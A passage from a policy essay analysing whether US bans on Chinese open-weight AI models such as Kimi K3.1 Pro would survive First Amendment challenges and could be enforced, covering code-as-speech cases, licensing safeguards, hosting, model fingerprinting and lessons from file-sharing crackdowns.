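The Sixth Circuit's 2000 decision in *Junger v. Daley* goes further and is binding in that circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But it told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the encryption export rules would pass.

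In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, from posting a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another. But it found that Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which wasn't speech. A government defending a restriction on weights would similarly argue that it objects to what a model does when someone runs it.

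The newest appellate ruling concerns files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol until the State Department intervened in 2013. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued, but it did not decide the free speech question. The federal government settled in 2018.

New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and the Third Circuit ruled against the company in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026), writing for the court, rejected the comparison with a musical score. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, but code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She borrowed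 the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be the best way to teach someone to rob a bank.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a court considers the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The court didn't apply the whole test to the gun files because the company's complaint didn't explain what they contained or how people used them. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, provided judges find the code expressive.

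In August the company asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between the Third and Sixth Circuits. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Sixth Circuit decides whether the First Amendment applies before considering a program's function, while the Third Circuit considers function first. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can ask for a response, so the order is weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

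### Whether weights are speech

Supporters of free-speech protection for published weights treat them as scientific information. In a 2024 comment to the government, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others relied on court cases about source code to warn that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much more like a machine part than source code. In his example, anyone who knows basic Python can follow a toy model's source code, but its weights are a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software. People mostly use weights to make a computer do something.

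However, some researchers do study the weights themselves. They look for the parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour and publish altered versions so that others can check their results. They need software to do this, just as astronomers need software to interpret telescope data. Rozenshtein considers a similar comparison, with the raw output of a seismograph, and replies that weights are not primarily used to describe the world. That is true of most users, but it's a poor reason to deny protection to researchers who use the weights as evidence.

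The Third Circuit's test could treat these users differently, because its result depends on the particular use that a law restricts. A university laboratory that shares a small model alongside a paper on how it works would have a fairly good claim, while a company that rents out Kimi K3.1 Pro would have a poor one, at least if it based that claim on the weights alone.

The company's customers might have a better argument, because people use models to write and to find information. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers, even though ink isn't speech either. Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by calling its object code functional. He thinks this will rarely matter, since most people use closed models or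 reach models through the cloud. His reply is strong against a challenge to a ban on downloads, but weaker if the government also bans hosting.

The users' argument is stronger if a model's answers are also speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that without First Amendment protection, the government could dictate those answers. The courts haven't resolved this question either. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to consider it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case then settled.

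### Foreign models and the TikTok decision

Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in what it publishes from Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. One of the cases involved a copy of the *Peking Review*. If weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 could rely on the same right.

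The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, preventing China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, was unrelated to what people said on the app. It also gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about the threat and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

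That decision would help the government restrict DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' prompts to China. It would help less with weights, because a copy of Kimi K3 on an American server sends no data to Moonshot. The government would need other reasons, such as the model's ability to attack networks or how easily outsiders can hijack it. These reasons are also unrelated to any message, so a ban supported by good evidence might pass intermediate scrutiny.

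Preventing propaganda would be a riskier justification for a ban. A law based on CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives would target the models for the content of their output, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. In the TikTok case, the Court upheld the law without relying on the government's fear that China would manipulate what users saw.

### Three possible laws

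Suppose courts decide that the First Amendment covers at least some weights, and Congress then makes it a crime to possess any copy of Kimi K3. The law would apply to a researcher who studies the file and to someone who has never run it. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it couldn't punish attacks or restrict use instead.

In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for possessing obscene films at home, although it could punish their sale. The Court later allowed bans on possessing child sexual abuse material, because producing it harms children and demand for it encourages more production. The government might justify a possession ban for a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, but it would struggle to justify a ban for a model that is mainly good at programming.

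A ban that covered derivative models might also be too vague for a criminal law. The Third Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's statute because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun has a definite answer. Prosecutors have to prove that answer, even though doing so may be hard in some cases. But section 1651 of the Senate defence bill would require deciding whether a heavily retrained model is still "substantially" derived from Kimi, and that question may have no definite answer.

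If the government required a licence before publication, Amazon, for example, would need permission to release the successor to Ergo. This would be a prior restraint on an American company, much like the one in Bernstein's case. If officials had open-ended discretion, a developer could challenge the whole system without waiting for a refusal. The government's best reply would be that people can't read model weights the way they could read the source code Bernstein wanted to publish.

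A ban on commercial hosting of models from named Chinese companies would probably be the easiest of these laws to defend. It most resembles the TikTok law, and it would regulate a commercial service while leaving researchers free to download the files and publish papers about them. It would still burden customers who can't run such a large model themselves, and if the servers were American, the government couldn't justify the ban by citing the flow of data to China.

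The licensing law is the most vulnerable if officials can refuse or delay a licence at will, because a court could strike it down without deciding how dangerous any model is. Congress could reduce this risk by adding deadlines and judicial review. The possession ban would then be the easiest to challenge, since better procedures wouldn't help a researcher whose copy is illegal. If courts decide that restricting weights doesn't burden speech, all three laws would probably survive, although courts could still strike down a criminal ban that defines derivatives too vaguely.

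### Safeguards for a licence

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because without them, a court could strike the system down after the government had come to depend on it.

The standard safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To refuse permission, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Court has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

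A law on model weights might give an agency 30 days to test a model against published limits on cyber and biological capability. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. To block the release, the agency would have to ask a judge to extend the delay and present its evidence, in a closed session if necessary. The developer could publish its research paper in the meantime.

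American export licensing falls well short of this. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case objected that the encryption rules set no reliable deadline for decisions, put few limits on officials' discretion and offered no proper judicial review. The 2018 law that authorizes today's export controls still exempts licensing decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, although developers could bring constitutional claims.

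However, a licence for weights might not need every *Freedman* safeguard. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in parks. It held that a content-neutral permit system needs clear standards and access to the courts, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. The government would argue that a licence based on a model's measured hacking ability is also content-neutral.

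### The export exclusion for published information

The Commerce Department could remove the weights of powerful models from its exclusion for published software without asking Congress, as it did with gun files and some encryption software. That would amount to requiring a licence before publication, which raises constitutional problems. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says that the exclusion reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. It also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have used the exclusion against the June directive by arguing that its software was widely disseminated. Anthropic never released the weights, so that argument requires treating public access to a service as publication of the model. The exclusion fits Kimi K3 much better because it is an open-weight model.

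### The exemption for informational materials

Treasury sanctions and the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules both depend on the emergency-powers act, which contains a firmer limit. Since 1988 the act has barred the president from using its powers to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994 to cover any format or medium, with examples including books, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

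Courts applied the exemption against President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 he issued an order under the emergency-powers act, and the Commerce Department then barred app stores from offering the app and planned to bar American companies from hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start, and the remaining restrictions in December. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania had blocked the restrictions in October, in a suit by three TikTok creators.

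The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos themselves. Both judges said that cutting off those services would at least indirectly stop people from exchanging videos, photographs and other information with users abroad. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on it. Congress acted against TikTok in 2024 through a separate statute, so the exemption didn't apply.

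It is unclear whether the exemption would protect Kimi K3. A file of weights could count as digital information, and downloading it from a Chinese hub imports it. But the judges in the TikTok cases were protecting videos and messages that people could watch and read. The government could argue that weights are a working product, like Kaspersky's antivirus software, which the Commerce Department banned under the same act. Treasury's sanctions rules also exclude exports of controlled software from the exemption, though they don't specify how to treat imports of weights.

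A ban on private use under the supply-chain power could therefore be challenged under both the exemption and the First Amendment. A new statute could avoid the exemption, as the 2024 TikTok law did, but would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### What the encryption controls achieved

In the early 1990s the United States put strong encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons. According to SAN, the rules required Bernstein to register as an arms dealer before he could publish Snuffle online. Americans could use any encryption domestically, but companies generally could export only weak versions. One common limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in about eight days by trying keys on spare computers.

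Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in the United States in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules didn't restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, exported the books legally and scanned them in Europe.

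Foreign companies also sold their own products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The export controls cost American companies sales, while foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list in November 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. It also allowed people to post encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. The court rulings in Bernstein's favour added pressure for these changes, as did foreign competition, industry lobbying and the growth of online shopping, which needed secure payments.

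In the Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras cites the encryption controls as an example of policymakers blaming a technology for its misuse. The comparison fits copying, since the American government couldn't take PGP back once people had it, and the same is true of Kimi K3. It also fits American export controls on weights, because foreign customers could turn to Moonshot, as they once turned to European encryption companies.

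The comparison with encryption controls is weaker for a ban on Chinese models inside the United States. Those controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, so foreign supply defeated them. A domestic ban could reduce American use even if the rest of the world kept using the models.

New frontier models are also harder to supply than encryption was. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, but training a rival to Kimi K3 takes computing power that few companies have. If China stopped its developers from publishing, other countries might not replace them quickly. K3.1 Pro is also far too big for the ordinary home computers that ran PGP, so most people who want to use it need a hosting company that the government can find.

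## How a ban would be enforced and where enforcement fails

Before an American company can use a Chinese open-weight model, the developer has to publish it, a hub has to distribute it, and someone with enough hardware has to run it. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, points out that open weights divide control of a model among several parties. A government can choose which party to act against, but some are much easier to observe than others.

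The table below takes the case of an American ban on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Accelerators are the specialised chips that run large models.

| Link in the chain | What the US government could order | What it could observe | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Americans not to deal with Moonshot | Announcements and public releases | Moonshot's decisions in Beijing; weights already published |
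| Model hub | An American hub to remove the model and its derivatives | Uploads, and the hub's download records | Hubs abroad; copies people downloaded earlier |
| Peer-to-peer copies | Individual users to stop sharing | Internet addresses of computers that share publicly | Users abroad; copies passed on privately |
| Cloud company | To refuse customers who run the model | Who rents how many accelerators, and for how long | What a customer runs, unless the company inspects the machine |
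| Hosting provider | To stop selling access | The models on sale, and their answers to test questions | Providers abroad |
| Business user | To stop using the model, or to disclose its use | Contracts, records and staff, through audits or subpoenas | Models hidden inside suppliers' software |
| Private machine | The owner to delete the model | Almost nothing without a search | Offline use |

### Where the government can see

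Hosting providers are the easiest target because they have to advertise what they sell. Orders to a few large providers would also affect a large share of American use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported in August 2026 that one American provider, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though not all of that goes to Chinese models.

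A hub could also remove K3.1 Pro's official page within minutes of an order, but finding the model's derivatives would take longer. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name the model they started from, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. More than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

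On peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to remove and no company to order to remove it. Investigators who join a public exchange can see the IP addresses of the other computers sharing the file, but they then have to pursue the owners one at a time.

Cloud companies know who their customers are but often don't know what they are doing. Mint reports that in November the Commerce Department announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely. A cloud company can apply such a rule by checking who the customer is. But to enforce a ban on a model, it would have to find out what an American customer has installed on a rented machine. Cloud companies generally promise not to look, and some offer machines whose memory even they can't read.

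Businesses have records and employees, and their lawyers warn them about penalties, but the government doesn't know how many of them use Chinese models. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines. The House committees took seven months to examine three cooperative companies, so examining thousands this way would be impractical. A ban on business use would depend mostly on companies obeying it voluntarily, with occasional audits and whistleblowers catching some of those that don't.

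### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta made the first serious attempt to take back a language model after its weights leaked. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that prohibited commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four models, about 220 gigabytes in total, on the message board 4chan.

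Meta responded with copyright notices, and GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a program that downloaded the weights. This did not affect the BitTorrent copies, and converted versions of LLaMA stayed on Hugging Face for months. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which quantized the smallest model to 4 bits and ran it on an ordinary laptop. By the time GitHub acted later that month, people could run LLaMA at home without contacting Meta or anyone else. In July Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

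The takedown failed to remove the model, but the licence affected companies and universities. Several groups trained replacements that businesses could legally use, including OpenLLaMA, which copied LLaMA's design but not its weights. The university researchers who built the chatbot Vicuna on LLaMA initially published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original weights themselves.

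A government ban would probably deter more people than Meta did when its LLaMA models leaked. Meta relied on copyright, which may not cover model weights, and it did not threaten anyone with prison. The leaked models were also small. The largest takes up about 33 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight, so the leak is a poor guide to what would happen with a model 40 times that size.

### What each size of model needs

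The memory that a model's weights take up is roughly

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 1 terabyte. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can download it in about 2.2 hours, and it fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Running the model is much harder. It has to fit in the accelerators' memory to answer at a useful speed. A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, at 141 gigabytes each, has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 1,000 of those, leaving only 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on, which is tight if many people use it at once.

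| Model | Size at 4 bits | Download at 1 gigabit a second | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 2 minutes | One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 377 GB | 50 minutes | Three 141 GB accelerators |
| 2 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | Eight 141 GB accelerators, barely |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | 1,400 GB | 3.1 hours | Ten 141 GB accelerators, so two servers |

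Real files are usually larger than this because 4-bit formats keep some numbers at higher precision. The copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face averages about 4.7 bits per weight. At that rate, the model with 2 trillion parameters would need nearly 1.2 terabytes and would no longer fit in the server. But newer accelerators have more memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold K3.1 Pro with room to spare.

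The limit for small models isn't exact either. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) used several local models, including one with 32 billion parameters that took roughly 21 gigabytes after quantization. The gaming card used in the study had only 12 gigabytes, so part of the model ran on the computer's ordinary processor, which was much slower but didn't change the answers.

A ban on hosting could control access to models of about a trillion parameters or more, because a server that runs one well costs several hundred thousand dollars and most users would have to rent one or pay a host. The ban wouldn't stop a bank, a university or a foreign intelligence service that owns such machines.

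The ban would do almost nothing to control models of around 30 billion parameters, since anyone with a good gaming computer can run them. GLM-5.2 needs more memory. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per parameter, though the computer couldn't serve many users. Most hobbyists couldn't afford one, but a small company or a criminal group easily could.

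### How long a hosting ban would hold

Small models improve too, so a gaming card will later run models with abilities that need a server today. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

A hosting ban can't delay access to an ability until someone publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models' average lag behind the closed frontier at four months in 2026. If that lag holds and models for gaming cards take an estimated 2 to 8 months more to reach the same level, a hosting ban would withhold the ability from people who have no server only during those 2 to 8 months.

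The true period is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may do worse at real work than their scores suggest. In its data, Alibaba's updated Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, eight months after OpenAI's o1, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index against o1's 52. But it scored 71% against o1's 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and it ranked slightly lower with users who compared answers side by side.

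Estimates from 2026 differ even more. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model in GLM-5.2's class would fit on one gaming card in about 18 months, and called this estimate conservative. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than GLM-5.2, which has almost 30 times as many parameters and came out two months earlier. By that measure, Osman's prediction came true almost immediately. But no comparable result shows that the small Qwen model matches GLM-5.2 at attacking networks, so the index is a weak basis for predicting when dangerous abilities will spread.

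Laptops with more memory make a ban harder to enforce. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to about 47 in May 2026, on unchanged hardware. That is a large improvement, though a model that scores 4.7 times as high isn't necessarily 4.7 times as capable.

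A ban on hosting would delay each new ability by months, perhaps by more than a year for long cyberattacks. It could keep delaying new abilities for as long as the newest models need servers. To make these delays last, a government would also have to ban small models, which it can't control through hosts.

### Recognising a model after someone has changed it

To enforce a ban that covers derivatives, investigators must be able to tell whether a file or online service is based on a banned model. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one.

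Uren reports that DoorDash told the House committees it checks model files by their hashes. This works because DoorDash only needs to confirm that a file is the one it approved. A hub could block exact copies of K3.1 Pro the same way. But fine-tuning and quantization produce new files with new hashes, so a list of banned hashes would miss nearly all derivatives, even those whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection.

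Comparing the weights themselves works much better. A neural network consists of many small units, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, while models trained from different random starting points have unrelated orders. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The test calculates how likely such a close match would be if the developers had trained the two models separately.

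Tracing a model to the one it was built from can work even after heavy retraining. Zhu and colleagues recognised Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2, although its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu, a model that leaked from Mistral, came from Llama 2.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool, modelDNA, to check models on Hugging Face without downloading them in full. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads samples of 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, compares them with stored samples from 37 known models and gives a result in about two minutes. On a scale where 1 means identical, a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

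Checking all 2.9 million repositories at two minutes each would take one computer about 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. A hub could therefore check everything it hosts.

Online hosts don't show their weights, so investigators have to judge a model's origin by its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a suspect model and a possible parent respond in the same way more often than unrelated models do.

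Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test whether a host is serving the model it advertises. They ask it about obscure facts at the edge of what the advertised model knows. The advertised model reliably repeats its answers to these questions, including wrong ones, while other models often answer differently. Suppose a host claims to sell Amazon's Ergo, and Ergo's own answers to 100 such questions vary at most 10% of the time. If the host's answers differ on 25 questions, the chance that the real Ergo would differ on that many is less than 1 in 70,000.

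The measured error rates are low, but mostly come from small samples:

| Study | What the investigator needs | What the test establishes | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Whether two models share an origin | 0 of 69 related pairs | Set by the chosen threshold |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | Which known model is the parent | 0 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
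| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Answers only | Whether one model derives from another | 10–20% of derivatives | 5–10% of positive results |
| Fang and colleagues | Answers only | Whether a host serves the model it names | 0 of 155 | 0 of 16 |

modelDNA raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. If Hugging Face checked every repository, even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. The test included only 13 derivatives, so the tool might also miss as many as one in five. Bin Adil and Aamir say their perfect score means only that they saw no errors at this scale. The provenance test used over 600 models, but none had more than 4 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to a model the size of Kimi.

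Fingerprinting results also depend on how the model has been modified. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprints after fine-tuning, compression and merging. With one method based on the weights, the similarity score fell almost to zero after a common form of compression. A newer method, TrFP, gave a near-perfect match for every fine-tuned model. Investigators would need to combine several methods. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat fingerprints that earlier researchers thought were robust.

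Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the new model contains none of the old one's weights. The Senate bill counts distilled models as derivatives, so investigators would have to prove distillation from company records or from similarities between the two models' answers. Similar answers are weak evidence, since both developers may have trained on the same public data.

The tools can sometimes measure how much of a banned model remains, which might help in applying a legal term like "substantially". Bin Adil and Aamir tested a model that its maker had mixed from three others in proportions of 36, 34 and 30%, and estimated 37, 35 and 29%. But someone has to tell the tool which source models to look for, and it can't determine how much retraining makes a model legally new.

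A strong match between two models might not settle a dispute over whether one was copied from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen, when unrelated models usually scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. An enforcement agency would need a public method and a laboratory that both sides accept, because a company could lose its product over the result.

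The tests on answers are less conclusive. If a host's answers don't match Ergo's, the investigator knows something is wrong but not that the host is serving Kimi, because a fine-tuned Ergo might also fail the test. A second test against K3.1 Pro could provide evidence, but it might miss a derivative that answers differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that this kind of fingerprint gives probabilities rather than cryptographic proof, and that no such test can catch a provider that has prepared for its questions.

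Still, these tests are cheap enough to use often. Fang and colleagues could check a service advertised as GPT-6 Astra for about $0.67. When they tested 28 services on six resale platforms, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found a failure rate of about 46% among unofficial resellers. One service sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, so its customers could have broken a ban on Chinese models without knowing it. These rates come from resellers and may not apply to large American hosts, which have much more to lose from mislabelling a model.

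### Hosts in other countries

An American who can't buy K3.1 Pro from Fireworks could still buy it from Moonshot or from a host in Singapore. The US government can't directly order those companies to refuse American customers. It can forbid Americans to pay them, which would stop most businesses from buying and make card payments difficult. It could also order American intermediaries such as OpenRouter to drop them.

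Detecting the remaining use would be hard. An internet provider can see that a customer is connected to a server in Singapore, but encryption hides the customer's questions and the name of the model. If the same server offers many legal models, the connection is weak evidence that the customer used a banned one.

The US government has some power over foreign hosts that depend on American suppliers. It could require such hosts to block American users as a condition of access to Nvidia's chips or American cloud services. A host that uses Chinese chips in China would have little reason to agree, and China's draft export controls wouldn't help, since they exclude access sold through an API.

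A ban on American hosts could also send more data to China, one of the risks it was meant to reduce, because startups that switched to Moonshot's own service would start sending their prompts there. Dean Ball advised leaving the largest cloud companies alone to avoid this kind of switch, but a ban that exempts them would leave most of the hosting in place.

### The cost of watching private machines

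A model on a private computer needs no internet connection, so it sends out nothing for the government to detect. The download might be visible, but it looks like any other. A small model is 15 gigabytes, about the size of two hours of high-quality video. A terabyte download is more noticeable, but an average American household downloads that much in about six weeks. Electricity use isn't a reliable sign either, because a server with eight accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

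The government would have to search people's computers to find copies of a banned model. Police generally need a warrant and specific grounds for suspicion to do this, and investigating each hobbyist would cost far more than the offence is likely to justify. Prosecutors could charge people whose copies turned up in other investigations or who boasted about them online, but that would catch very few of the people who have copies.

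Automatic scanning would cost less per machine but would be politically much harder. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. That system only had to recognise known images, whereas scanning for banned models would mean recognising derivatives on every home computer, for an offence most people consider far less serious.

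Governments would therefore probably treat possession like most private copying and leave individuals alone unless they distribute the files. A ban on possession would then mainly give prosecutors another charge against people they were already investigating.

### Is a ban enforceable?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a ban on open-weight models can be enforced. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He says bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that an American ban can reach both. A banned model would then circulate underground, he argues, and most companies and ordinary users wouldn't want it.

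The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would be futile. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," he says. He argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

MacCarthy is largely right about companies, which need reliable service and have assets to lose. Cursor told Congress it would explore dropping Chinese models before any law required it. The LLaMA leak made businesses similarly cautious, even though anyone could get the file. He is also right about most individuals when a model has 2 trillion parameters, because they can't run it without a host.

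Attackers would not have to use an American platform or cloud. They could run a small model on their own computers, or a large one on their own servers or through a foreign host. Vapor Panda, the Chinese-linked group that CrowdStrike caught using DeepSeek, would need nothing from an American company. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts and users are the real enforcement problem, and proposes that the United States cooperate with China against narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons. That might work for a model that both governments fear, but Beijing has little reason to help keep Kimi out of the American market.

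MacCarthy also compares a ban to gun control. The comparison is weak because someone has to manufacture each gun, while copying a model costs almost nothing. His other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, are closer because they also involve digital files.

Peng exaggerates how fast large models spread. A small model takes minutes to download, but K3.1 Pro takes about three hours at a gigabit a second, even when quantized to 4 bits. This hardly affects his argument, since three hours is still far too short for any government to respond. The bigger problem is that he equates having a copy with being able to use it. Few of the millions of people who could store K3.1 Pro could run it at a useful speed.

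Whether the ban is worth enforcing depends on whose use the government wants to prevent. A ban on hosting and business use could greatly reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models, even if the government never looked for private copies. It would do little against foreign hackers, and it would keep dangerous abilities from Americans without servers only until smaller models had the same abilities.

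## What bans on file-sharing, alcohol and drugs achieved

Researchers have measured what happened after crackdowns on unlicensed copying of music and films, on alcohol in the United States in the 1920s, and on websites that sell illegal drugs. The American campaigns against encryption and Bitcoin are less useful as evidence because neither led to an outright ban, according to the Atlantic Council article.

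### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Songs went directly between users, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song, so the record companies had a single target. They sued, a federal appeals court ruled against Napster in February 2001, and the service shut down that July.

Napster's successors didn't use a central index. Grokster's software searched other users' computers, so the company argued that it couldn't control what they copied. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company that promotes its software as a tool for infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster closed that November, but the copies people had already installed kept working.

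No company controls BitTorrent, so copyright holders had even fewer parties to sue. People still needed a way to find files, so copyright holders went after the websites that index them. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men behind the best known of these websites, The Pirate Bay, but the site stayed online.

The court victories changed how people copied files but didn't stop the copying. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster's launch, and that home video sales fell by 27% in the four years after BitTorrent's. Piracy wasn't the only cause, since buyers could also start buying single songs instead of albums, but most studies find that piracy reduced sales.

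### Lawsuits and warnings

In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individual users, and by the end of 2008 it had targeted more than 30,000 people. A study of this campaign, summarised by Danaher and colleagues, found that people shared fewer files but that most of the material remained available. A song stays available on a file-sharing network as long as a few people keep offering it.

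In 2009, Sweden made it easier for copyright holders to sue file-sharers. Music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal after enforcement proved lax.

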